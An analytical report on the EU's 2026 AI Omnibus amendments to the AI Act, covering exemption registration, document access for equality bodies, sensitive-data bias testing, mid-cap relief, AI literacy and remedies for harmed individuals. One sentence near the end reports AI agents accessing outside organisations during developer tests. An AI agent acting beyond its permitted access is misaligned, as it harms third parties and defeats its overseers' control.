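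They firmly opposed ending registration because it would make providers significantly less accountable, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another law firm, Abreu Advogados, reports their view that registration lets the public and the authorities trace these systems. The EDPS is also the market surveillance authority for AI that EU institutions use, so it would have to find wrongly exempted systems itself.

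The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, took a milder position on 18 March. It broadly supported the AI Omnibus, including the delay and the easier rules for mid-sized companies. But it did not want a provider's classification to remain purely internal, and asked for a procedure requiring providers to register it or notify national authorities "where necessary".

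Of the two options in the EESC's request, notification would give the authorities their overview and might deter some providers, but the public would still see nothing. Parliament had proposed something similar in its 2023 negotiating position on the original Act, under which providers would have notified the authority of an exemption and the authority would have had three months to object. The EESC's words "where necessary" also left open who would decide when a notification was needed. Even so, the EESC, which agreed with most of the Commission's proposal, had rejected the idea that an internal document was enough.

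### What Parliament and the Council kept

The final text that Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 did not include the deletion. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves Article 49(2) and the duties in Article 6(4) as they were. Its only change to registration is in Article 1(42), which removes point 7 (the summary of the grounds for the exemption) and point 9 (the list of member states where the system is available) from the list of information in Annex VIII, Section B.

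Recital 22 of the new law begins much like the Commission's version, with a promise to streamline compliance and reduce costs. Unlike the Commission, the lawmakers concluded that registration of exempted systems remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. They did not explain why these two items in particular were disproportionate.

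The saving must be tiny. If the two items took up a full hour of the 2.5 the Commission allowed, a company would save €40, and all 1,485 companies would save less than €60,000 a year. The provider has to set out its grounds in the internal assessment anyway, so it could have copied the summary from there. The argument for dropping the list of countries is slightly better, because a provider would have had to update the entry whenever it entered a new market. For online software available throughout the EU, readers would also have learned little from the list.

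In June, nine organisations wrote in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that they were glad the worst outcome had not happened. They refused to celebrate, however, because the shorter register entry would make it harder to follow AI systems across borders. That criticism is fair, because the register alone no longer allows the comparison between countries that the February signatories wanted. The provider's address shows where the company is based, but not where it sells.

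The signatories slightly overstated the other loss when they wrote that the reasons for self-exemption disappear from the public entry. Point 6 of the list remains, so the provider must still name the condition it relies on, but the entry no longer includes its explanation of why the system meets that condition.

The signatories got most of what they asked for, but the February letter's contribution to this result is hard to judge because the data protection authorities, the EESC and the European doctors' committee CPME had also objected to the deletion. The Commission's case was also unusually weak by its own figures, and lawmakers could restore the duty without costing companies much.

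Registration will start later than planned. The 2026 law did not postpone Article 49 itself, but providers have nothing to register until Article 6(3) applies to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. Article 49(2) requires providers to register a system before it goes on the market, so a tool launched before that date will probably never need to be registered, unless the company later replaces it with a new product.

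### An example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company in Estonia launches a CV-screening tool in January 2028 and sells it in Germany, Poland and Spain. The company exempts the tool, claiming that it only prepares applications for a recruiter to read. But in its advertising, the company promises employers a shortlist of the ten best candidates. If the tool ranks people by their suitability for a job, it is profiling them, and the exemption is unlawful.

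An outsider who searched the public register would find the following under each version of the law:

| Information about the tool | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the provider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product name, and whether it is still on the market | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Condition relied on ("preparatory task") | Yes | No | Yes |
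| Summary of the grounds for the exemption | Yes | No | No |
| Countries where it is available | Yes | No | No |
| The provider's full written assessment | No; authorities on request | No; authorities on request | No; authorities on request |

Under the 2024 text, a Spanish trade union could look up recruitment tools and see that this one was available in Spain. It might read in the summary that the software never scores candidates and that recruiters see every application. The union could compare these claims with the advertising, ask some recruiters how they use the tool, and take the contradiction to the Spanish authority.

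Under the Commission's proposal, the union would have found no entry and could not have told why. The provider might have exempted the tool, launched it before the rules applied, decided its use was outside Annex III, or broken the law. The Spanish authority could have demanded the written assessment, but only after learning of the tool some other way.

Under the final law, the union can find the tool and see that the provider calls it preparatory. If the union also knows how the tool is advertised, it has enough to raise a complaint, so the shorter entry can still expose an obvious misclassification. A more careful provider would be harder to catch, because the union can no longer read the claim that recruiters see every application and ask the recruiters whether it is true. The Spanish authority also cannot filter the register for tools on sale in Spain, so it would have to ask each provider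 or search for Spanish customers.

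## 12 March 2026: equality and human rights bodies on oversight, sensitive data and company size

A month after the letter about the register, Equinet and ENNHRI published a joint statement on both digital omnibuses. The two networks represented more than 60 independent public authorities in over 40 European states, including some outside the EU. Equality bodies support victims of discrimination and investigate complaints, while human rights institutions monitor fundamental rights more broadly. Some of these authorities are also fundamental rights bodies under the AI Act and can obtain documents about high-risk systems. They had practical experience of investigating discrimination, but they were also defending their own powers.

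The statement came late, one day before the Council adopted its negotiating mandate and six days before Parliament's committees voted. On 13 March the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the statement to two senators to follow up its email *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). On 17 March the senators' committees were due to question two ministers about the Dutch negotiating position. By then the national governments had agreed their common position, so the senators could influence only what the Netherlands did during the trilogue.

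Five of the networks' eight recommendations concerned the AI Act, and the other three concerned the GDPR. On the AI Act, the networks asked lawmakers to keep the registration of self-exemptions, fundamental rights bodies' direct access to documents, the August 2026 starting date, the strict limits on using sensitive data, and the binding duty to train staff. They discussed company size separately and did not make it a core recommendation.

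Equinet and ENNHRI were more conciliatory than most campaign groups. They acknowledged that the Commission was trying to solve practical problems and smaller companies should not bear a disproportionate administrative burden. They wanted the high-risk duties to start "preferably" on the original date, and otherwise with as little delay as possible. They endorsed, in general, the wider use of sensitive data to find bias, which EDRi and ECNL opposed. But they did not accept that the amendments were merely technical, and they argued that nobody could properly assess a law before most of it applied.

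### Access to documents under Article 77

Suppose an equality body receives complaints that a CV-screening tool rejects people with foreign-sounding names. To investigate, it needs to know which data the provider used to train the tool and how the provider tested it for bias. Article 77 of the 2024 text gave fundamental rights bodies the power to request and access the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk Annex III systems, if they needed it for their work. They had to inform the market surveillance authority of a request but did not have to make it through that authority. If the documents were not enough, the bodies could ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

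The Commission proposed that these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority instead. The authority would hand over the documents, after obtaining them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The authority and the fundamental rights body would also have to assist each other.

This would let a company deal with one authority instead of answering similar questions from several, and that authority might already have the file and staff who understand it. The EDPB and EDPS supported a central point of contact because it would be more efficient. They asked lawmakers to make clear that the market surveillance authority's role was administrative and that data protection authorities would keep their independence and powers.

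The change would affect data protection authorities less, since the GDPR already lets them demand information directly from companies. Equality bodies and human rights institutions depend more on national law. Equinet and ENNHRI warned that a market surveillance authority could delay a request, filter the information or lack the staff to handle it. They also disliked the phrase "subject to the conditions specified in this Article" because it left them unsure what else could restrict access. They accepted necessity and proportionality as conditions and welcomed cooperation in principle, but feared that a binding duty of assistance would strain their resources and compromise their independence.

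The networks also made two legal arguments. A 2024 EU directive on equality bodies requires member states to give these bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. The Paris Principles, the UN standards for national human rights institutions, call for free access to documents without prior written notice. Neither argument proves that the AI Act must provide direct access, because a country can provide it in its own law. The practical risk is greatest in countries that have not done so.

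In the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), the two lead committees kept the indirect route but added protections, most of which are in the final law. The market surveillance authority must act "without undue delay" and provide the material electronically in a machine-readable format. Article 77 now leaves the bodies' existing powers and independence untouched, and recital 36 confirms that they may still approach companies directly where another EU or national law allows it. The committees also wanted every request for assistance to state its purpose and reasons, but lawmakers dropped this requirement, which could have given a market surveillance authority an excuse to reject requests.

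The new wording also seems broader in one respect that the critics did not mention. The 2024 power covered only documentation on high-risk Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with "any information or documentation" under the Act, without limiting it to those systems. An equality body could probably ask for a provider's written assessment of why its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, or for documents about a medical device.

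Even so, EDRi and its co-signatories called the result disappointing. They were particularly concerned about bodies that monitor AI in policing and migration, where an extra step could delay access to information. Their criticism is justified for countries where an equality body has no separate power to demand documents. The body then depends on the market surveillance authority to obtain them, and Article 77 sets no deadline in days and no procedure for challenging a refusal. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, that authority will probably be the Commission's AI Office, so even a small national body would have to send its request to Brussels.

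Article 77, which lets fundamental rights bodies request providers' technical documentation, began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of Annex III systems do not have to write that documentation until December 2027.

### Sensitive data and the search for bias

Privacy law can make discrimination harder to detect. The GDPR forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A company that does not know who belongs to which group may be unable to tell whether its software treats the groups differently.

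A hiring tool might shortlist 180 of 1,000 job applicants. The company cannot tell from this overall rate of 18% whether the tool discriminates. If it knows which 200 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, it may find that the tool chose 10% of them (20 people) but 20% of the other 800 (160 people). That difference would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of unlawful discrimination. Deleting ethnic origin from the training data would not necessarily help, because the tool could still rely on details related to it, such as postcodes or schools.

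Article 10(5) of the 2024 text allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data in exceptional cases, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can test for bias on those grounds under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The Commission proposed moving this permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of every other AI system or model. It also dropped the word "strictly", which became one of the main points of dispute. The test changed as follows:

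| Who may use the data | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Parliament's committees | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems; providers and deployers of other AI | No permission in the Act | Necessary and proportionate | Necessary | Strictly necessary |

Under every version, a provider of a high-risk system must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The stricter test also affects how much sensitive data it may use and for how long. Suppose a company wants to record the ethnic origin of all its users because a larger sample would make its bias test more reliable. It might call this necessary, but to show that it was strictly necessary, it would have to explain why a smaller sample could not reveal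 the bias. The company must record its reasons, which a data protection authority can examine.

The company must also restrict access to the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes), and delete it once the bias has been corrected. It may not pass the data to others. Read literally, this ban prevents an employer who finds bias in a hiring tool from giving the underlying data to the software company that could correct it, although the employer could still report the results.

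Equinet and ENNHRI agreed that bias outside high-risk systems could justify using sensitive data. They worried that companies would start collecting such data routinely without doing much about discrimination. They wanted companies to give separate justifications for collecting data during development and for checking a system that people already use. They also thought the permission should be tied to specific duties to prevent discrimination.

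One of their objections, that the words "as appropriate" weakened the whole list of safeguards, rests on a misreading. The Commission's text, as the European Parliament reproduces it, has "as applicable", which refers to the various data protection laws, and it also requires companies to meet all the conditions. But the next paragraph, on deployers and on providers of other AI, was ambiguous because it referred to safeguards "set out in this paragraph" and contained none. Parliament's committees removed the ambiguity by stating that all the conditions in the first paragraph applied.

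The EDPB and EDPS recommended a further limit, allowing sensitive data to be used only in defined situations where the possible harm from bias was sufficiently serious. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they also wanted to keep the strict necessity requirement and clarify how the provision relates to the GDPR.

The final law partly follows this advice. Deployers and providers of other AI may use the data only to address biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. But "negative impact on fundamental rights" is a broad category and may cover less serious cases than the data protection authorities intended. Under the law, the permission also creates no obligation to look for or correct bias, so the networks did not get the link to specific duties they wanted.

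ECNL and EDRi opposed the extension itself. ECNL said that using sensitive data is only one of several ways to tackle algorithmic discrimination, and that the Act already had suitable measures for high-risk systems. EDRi and its co-signatories warned that advanced AI tools can easily identify people in pseudonymised data. They also noted that systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the Act's requirements. This is a serious problem because a data protection authority can punish misuse only if it discovers it, and providers of these systems do not have to prepare the technical documentation that might reveal it.

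Still, there are good reasons for the extension. Recital 9 gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from getting a service even if the system is not high-risk. Deployers may also need to run their own tests, since a tool that worked fairly on the provider's data may perform differently on a particular employer's applicants. If only providers of high-risk systems could use the relevant data, other companies might be unable to tell that they were discriminating.

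Moving the rule from Article 10 to Article 4a was also meant to exempt it from the delay to the high-risk duties, so that providers could begin testing before those duties start. The disadvantage is that they can now use sensitive data for high-risk systems well before they must meet the Act's requirements on documentation and risk management.

### Lighter rules for small mid-caps

The 2024 text already let small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, submit simplified technical documentation, and it set more lenient fines for them. Microenterprises, the smallest SMEs, could also simplify parts of their quality management system. The Commission proposed extending the simplified documentation and more lenient fines to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and turnover under €150 million, and extending simplified quality management to all SMEs.

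Equinet and ENNHRI objected that safeguards should depend on an AI system's risk, not its provider's size. This argument is particularly strong for software, because a company with 100 employees can sell a hiring tool that assesses millions of people, while a much larger manufacturer may use AI only to sort its own invoices. EDRi and its co-signatories added that small mid-caps can develop systems for surveillance or for decisions that exclude people from services. The small mid-cap thresholds may also rise to 1,000 employees and €200 million.

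The European Parliament and Council reply that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and that a growing company should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. Avoiding penalties for growth is reasonable, but a company will now face the same problem when it outgrows the small mid-cap category.

The companies gain less than EDRi and its co-signatories suggested with the word "exemptions". A small mid-cap with a high-risk system must still meet all the high-risk duties. Its documentation must cover every element that a large company's does, but it may use a simpler form designed by the Commission. The bodies that assess certain systems before sale must accept this form. The final law also requires providers of every size to maintain the rigour needed to comply.

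How much information is lost will depend on the form. ECNL noted in May that the Commission had not yet explained what "simplified" would mean, and feared that the change would reduce scrutiny. A shorter form that leaves out repetition would do little harm, but one that lets a provider describe its bias tests in a sentence would make it hard for an authority, or an equality body that later obtains the file, to judge whether the tests were adequate.

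The relief on fines is easier to measure. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, a large company faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs the limit is the lower of the two, and the same now applies to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million. A €3 million fine could still hurt a company of that size, but it is a weaker deterrent for a firm whose product affects a large number of people.

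Lawmakers narrowed the Commission's proposal in two places. Small mid-caps that engage in a banned practice do not get the lower limit on fines, so their maximum remains €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. SMEs can use simplified quality management only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, which excludes subsidiaries of larger groups.

The change to quality management could matter more than the relief for mid-caps. According to the European Parliament's committee report, 99.8% of companies in the EU are SMEs, while the Commission expected only 1,250 small mid-caps to benefit from simpler documentation. A quality management system covers a provider's procedures for testing, handling data, reporting incidents and correcting faults. The law provides that simplification will not lower the level of protection, but the Commission must first write guidelines on which elements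 companies may simplify.

### The duty to train staff

Article 4 of the 2024 text required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the law firm William Fry's comparison of that text with the Commission's proposal. A company had to make a serious effort to reach a sufficient level, taking into account what its staff already knew and whom the system would affect, but it did not have to guarantee the result. The Commission proposed to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training.

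Equinet and ENNHRI objected that this would move responsibility from the companies that develop and use AI to public authorities that are often short of money. Like ECNL, they also feared that untrained staff would not recognise when a system was infringing someone's rights. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, agreed that the duty should stay. Pingen reports in the legal journal eucrim that both bodies consider AI literacy essential for understanding risks and complying with the law. They did not object to new duties for governments, so long as these supplemented the companies' own duty.

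The Commission reasonably complained that a single, vague duty could not suit every business, but it could have addressed this by publishing examples or limiting the duty to riskier uses. The Council presidency moved partway towards the second option in February. According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a note on its compromise text, the revised recital would make clear that providers and deployers of high-risk systems "remain subject to obligations related to AI literacy".

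Parliament's committees went further and restored a softer duty for all companies. The final version, which is close to theirs, requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations.

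EDRi and its co-signatories wrote that the law shifts the main responsibility for AI literacy towards the Commission and member states. That describes the original proposal better than the final text, which first places a duty on companies and then requires public authorities to help them meet it. ECNL more precisely said that companies now have to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee it.

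The difference would matter if, for example, a welfare office gave its caseworkers only a 20-minute video about AI. Under the 2024 text, an authority could ask whether this was a serious attempt to give them sufficient knowledge for decisions about benefits. Now the office could answer that the video supports their development and that the law sets no minimum level. The authority would have a harder case, though it could still object that a general video ignores the people affected and the context in which staff use the system, both of which the office must consider. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4 and leaves the penalties to member states.

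Recital 8 still contains the Commission's argument that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", although Parliament's committees had deleted it. Neither that argument nor the Commission's estimate of savings on training, which assumed that the obligation would end, fits well with a law that keeps it. Companies may save something under the softer wording, but only if they cut back on training.

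## 18 March 2026: CDT Europe's argument that people harmed by AI have too few remedies

In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), two members of CDT Europe's staff, argued that the AI Act gives people wronged by an AI system very little recourse and that the AI Omnibus would make matters worse. The article appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on the day Parliament's committees voted on their report. Six days earlier, Equinet and ENNHRI had written mainly about what public bodies can find out.

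The lawmakers who wrote the AI Act deliberately left redress to other laws. In recital 170 of the 2024 text, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 170*, they wrote that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights are harmed by the use of AI. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier call this assumption misguided, because each of the other laws has gaps or is hard to use against AI. A claimant also needs evidence of how the system works, which the AI Act's documentation and registration duties could help supply. Weakening those duties would therefore weaken claims under equality law, even though the AI Omnibus does not amend that law.

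The article attributes its finding to research by CDT Europe but does not describe the method or give figures on how many people have sought redress over AI, or how many succeeded. It compares laws, and readers can check the comparison against the texts. Lazaro Cabrera had earlier moderated a conference panel on the same subject. According to CPDP's *Effective Remedies for AI-Induced Harms*, the panel's questions included whether market surveillance authorities should treat complaints about AI as data protection authorities treat complaints under the GDPR.

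### An explanation and a complaint

The AI Act gives individuals two tools. The first is the right to an explanation in Article 86, which appears with the 2026 amendments in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The system must be high-risk under Annex III and outside critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

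Lazaro Cabrera and Maier note that scholars think courts could read this right more narrowly than lawmakers intended. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) reads it more generously, as covering the main parameters, logic and factors behind a decision. That would help someone who was refused credit because the bank had the wrong address. It would help less with discrimination. Discrimination can usually be detected only by comparing many decisions, and Article 86 does not mention other people's results or the provider's tests.

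The right is also hard to enforce. Article 99 sets no fine for refusing to explain, so any penalty depends on national law. The right probably has no practical effect until the high-risk rules for Annex III systems start in December 2027.

The other tool is a complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Anyone can complain, including an organisation the system has not affected. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier object that complainants have no procedural safeguards, that the authority need not reply or investigate, and that no court reviews what it does.

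This is an accurate reading of Article 85, though a country can offer complainants more. Sacchetto and Carrer (2026), in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, looked for practical ways to do so by making access to justice easier in Italy. Without such national rules, a complaint works more like a tip to an inspector than a legal claim. It may lead to a fine or a correction, but the complainant gets no compensation.

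### Data protection and equality law

The GDPR gives individuals stronger rights than the AI Act does. They can sue a company that misuses their data and take a data protection authority to court for failing to act on a complaint. They can also ask which data a company holds about them and, if a decision was fully automated, ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier see two difficulties with using the GDPR against AI. The first, which they call the problem of many hands, is that the party mainly responsible under the GDPR, the "controller" who decides why and how to process personal data, does not match the AI Act's provider or deployer. An employer is usually the controller for its applicants' CVs, but a software company that reuses those CVs to improve its product may be one too. The second difficulty is that the GDPR's strong complaint procedure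 covers only breaches of the GDPR. A complaint that a provider skipped the AI Act's bias tests goes through that Act's weaker procedure, even in a country where the data protection authority enforces both laws.

Nikiforov (2026) adds in *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap* that the GDPR's remedies ultimately depend on identifiable people, whereas an algorithm can harm a group that exists only because the software grouped those people together. Its members may not know they belong to it.

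Equality law has the most useful rule for claimants. Once a person presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden shifts to the defendant to prove that there was none. The Court of Justice developed this rule for cases in which the employer held all the information. In *Danfoss* (1989), a close parallel to cases involving AI, women could not tell why they earned less because their employer's pay system was opaque. The Court justified the rule by reasoning that workers would have no effective means of enforcing equal pay without it (quoted in a training presentation by Xenidis, 2024).

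Lazaro Cabrera and Maier praise the rule but think that algorithms push it "to its limits". They also criticise equality law for focusing on individual cases, which leaves the claimant with the cost and risk of a lawsuit and does little about structural inequality. This second criticism is a little too broad. In *Feryn*, another case in Xenidis's presentation, there was no individual victim, but a Belgian equality body sued an employer over its public statements about whom it would hire. The Court accepted that sanctions could include an injunction or a finding of discrimination published at the employer's expense. Equality bodies in countries that allow such cases could bring them over hiring software.

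Opacity matters most before the burden of proof shifts, because the claimant must first find facts that suggest discrimination. Grozdanovski (2025), in *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act*, examined which EU laws could give claimants this knowledge before a trial, and found the selective approach to transparency questionable for access to justice. After the shift, opacity becomes the defendant's problem, because an employer that cannot explain its software will struggle to prove the software is fair.

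### Collective actions

A group can share the cost of a lawsuit that no single member could afford. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved consumer organisations and public bodies sue on behalf of many consumers for an injunction or compensation, including over breaches of the AI Act. In *AI x Dispute Resolution*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects the directive to make it easier to combine claims over AI-related harms in one case.

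Lazaro Cabrera and Maier are less optimistic. These cases are expensive, funding is hard to find, and the directive leaves each member state to decide how to reduce the cost. Experience so far supports them. In November 2025, more than two years after the directive should have been in force everywhere, Baker McKenzie (2025) knew of only a limited number of claims across the EU. Spain still had no law implementing the directive in September 2026. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026) counted 53 postponements of the Spanish parliament's deadline for amendments.

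The directive also protects people only as consumers. It suits borrowers and insurance customers, but job applicants, pupils and benefit claimants, who are among the main groups the high-risk rules protect, would probably not qualify. The GDPR separately allows non-profit bodies to represent people, which is a more promising option for these groups, at least where the complaint concerns personal data.

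### The withdrawn liability directive and its partial replacement

In 2022 the Commission made the case for an AI Liability Directive in a text published by EUbusiness. It argued that national liability rules were "not equipped to handle claims for damage caused by AI-enabled products and services". A victim normally has to identify the right defendant, then show what it did wrong, what damage followed and how the fault caused the damage. This can be close to impossible when the system is complex and opaque.

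The directive would have made this easier, according to the law firm Wiggin. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. Another law firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, notes that a defendant who ignored a disclosure order would also have been presumed to be at fault. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier mainly stress that a potential claimant could have asked for the evidence before deciding whether to sue.

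The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* reports that the Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement". CDT called the decision a "significant setback" in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*.

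Campaigners had never considered the directive sufficient, however. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published in April, they complained that people would still have had to prove that an operator was at fault, and asked for liability without fault. They gave the example of a welfare claimant who would have to show that a risk assessment system had led to an unjustified loss of benefits. The March 2026 article mentions only the directive's advantages, so it presents the proposal more favourably than CDT did a year earlier.

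The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and it lets people claim compensation for defective products, including software, without proving fault. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026). If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier object that this can happen only after the claimant has sued, so people may give up or accept a poor settlement without knowing how strong their case was. They also regret that the directive leaves compensation for non-material harm to national law.

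For many Annex III systems, the gap in remedies is wider than the article suggests. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination or a lost job opportunity does not by itself lead to liability. The April 2025 letter also pointed out that people cannot use the directive against deployers, although the article says the disclosure rule helps against both providers and deployers. But the article understates the directive's coverage of mental health harm, which includes medically recognised psychological injury.

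### An example: a rejected job applicant

Suppose an accountant who spent three years at home with her children applies to a private insurance company in the autumn of 2028. She is rejected four minutes later, at eleven at night, and suspects that the company uses software that marks down gaps in a CV. More women than men take breaks to care for children, so this could be indirect discrimination, which is when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without a good reason. The software came on the market that spring, and its provider has registered it as high-risk.

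| What she needs to find out | AI Act document that could help | Can she get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the insurer used AI | Notice to people about whom an Annex III system helps to make decisions | Yes, the insurer must tell her |
| What information the tool uses | Register entry, with the instructions for use | Yes, if she knows the product's name |
| How the tool affected her application | Explanation under Article 86 | Yes, on request |
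| What the tool did with her CV | Logs, which the insurer keeps for at least six months | No right under the AI Act |
| Whether women do worse than men | Provider's technical documentation, including test results | No right under the AI Act |
| Whether the insurer assessed the risk of discrimination | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Probably none exists, because the duty does not cover ordinary private employers |

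The documents at the top of the table may be enough to start a case. The register entry for a high-risk system briefly describes the system's data and operating logic. If the entry or the instructions show that the tool rewards continuous employment, she can combine this with public statistics on who takes career breaks. A court could then presume discrimination, and the insurer would have to justify the rule or prove that it had no discriminatory effect.

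Her case is much harder if the tool has no explicit rule and learned from past hiring decisions to prefer people without gaps. The instructions may not mention this, and she would need test results or data on other applicants. Equality law does not guarantee her access to either. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a judge could treat the employer's refusal to give any information as a sign of discrimination.

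She could still complain to the market surveillance authority, which can demand the technical documentation but need not tell her what it finds. An equality body could request the documents through that authority. Otherwise she would have to sue and, if national procedure allows it, ask the court to order disclosure, but the insurer may lawfully have deleted the logs by then.

If the insurer had built the tool itself, it would hold all the documents, and a court order against it alone would be enough. An explainer from CDT (2025) points out that an employer that develops its own system can be both provider and deployer.

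If the provider had exempted the tool from the high-risk rules, the insurer would not owe her a notice or an explanation, and she might never learn that it had used the tool.

### How much of the problem comes from the AI Omnibus

Most of the weaknesses that Lazaro Cabrera and Maier describe predate the AI Omnibus. The right to an explanation and the complaint procedure date from 2024, and the Commission withdrew the liability directive nine months before it proposed amending the AI Act. In 2023 Parliament had also wanted a right to a judicial remedy, but only the complaint and the explanation survived the negotiations. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier acknowledge this when they call weak redress a core weakness of the Act itself. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter published in 2025, had already found the law lacking in "effective mechanisms for redress".

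CDT Europe's argument about the AI Omnibus concerns evidence. It objects to simplified documentation for more companies and to the omission of information about exempted systems, a change already in the compromise texts at the time. The example suggests that both changes would have a limited effect on claimants. Claimants have no right to the technical documentation, so a shorter form harms them only indirectly, when an authority, an equality body or a court obtains the file and finds too little in it. The shorter register entry affects claimants more directly, but only those who already know or suspect which product made the decision.

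The delay does more damage than either. The accountant's notice, explanation and register entry all depend on duties that start 16 months later than planned. Someone rejected by a similar tool in early 2027 has none of them, and the provider does not have to have written the documentation that a court might later order it to disclose. A tool already on the market when the duties begin may never have to comply. CDT Europe asked for the high-risk safeguards to apply promptly but did not connect the delay with the problem of evidence, although that connection is the best support for its thesis.

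### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents of new liability rules had strong support in Parliament. In the internal market committee, the EPP, Renew and Patriots groups rejected the AI liability directive in an opinion, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that some committee members called it "unnecessary and premature". The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had asked in January 2025 for the directive to be withdrawn, saying it would add complexity and hinder innovation. A critic in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* expected the directive to encourage lawsuits that existing rules could resolve or that claimants would lose anyway.

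A rejected applicant can already sue for discrimination, and someone who loses a benefit can usually appeal to a national court whether or not an official used AI. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier do not discuss such appeals, although recital 170 refers to national as well as EU law. National courts must also respect EU law when they hear these claims. Rimkute (2025), in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, argues that EU law's requirement of effective remedies still shapes AI liability cases that no EU directive covers. A judge could rely on that requirement to relax a standard of proof that no victim could meet, but claimants cannot know in advance whether one will.

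But opponents of the liability directive also relied on the EU's preventive rules, arguing, in Mason Hayes & Curran's summary, that the vast range of law applying before a product reaches the market already keeps AI safe. The AI Act's high-risk duties are a large part of that law, and the Commission proposed postponing them nine months after it dropped the directive. One can reasonably argue that strong prevention reduces the need for compensation, or that companies can have more time for prevention because courts can compensate victims, but it is harder to defend both positions at once.

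The debate resumed in October 2026 after reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had accessed outside organisations during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks of such agents. Several members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law. Virkkunen's claim was about preventing harm, so it does not settle who would compensate an organisation that an agent had damaged.

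### What the authors asked for and what lawmakers did

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier asked for a stronger chapter on remedies in the AI Act, better collective actions, and a reversed burden of proof in cases involving AI. They also wanted meaningful transparency and enough staff for the enforcement authorities. They asked lawmakers negotiating the AI Omnibus to apply the high-risk safeguards promptly, strengthen the limits on using sensitive data, and close the loopholes that let dangerous systems escape scrutiny.

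The article contained no draft wording for these changes, and the deadline for amendments in Parliament had passed a month earlier. Many of the changes would also have required amending other laws. A longer version of Article 85, with a duty to reply and a right to go to court, would have fitted into the AI Omnibus, but according to the article, none of the proposals included steps to strengthen redress.

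The final law did not strengthen remedies either. It kept the 2024 wording of Articles 85 and 86 and left the burden of proof unchanged. Lawmakers did restore the strict test for using sensitive data, and in recital 29 they called for adequate resources for the Commission's AI Office, though a recital cannot guarantee a budget. They also added fines for supply-chain companies that breach certain duties to cooperate and share information under Article 25. This may ease the problem of many hands, since a provider needs its suppliers' information to document a system properly, but it gives claimants no new access to information.

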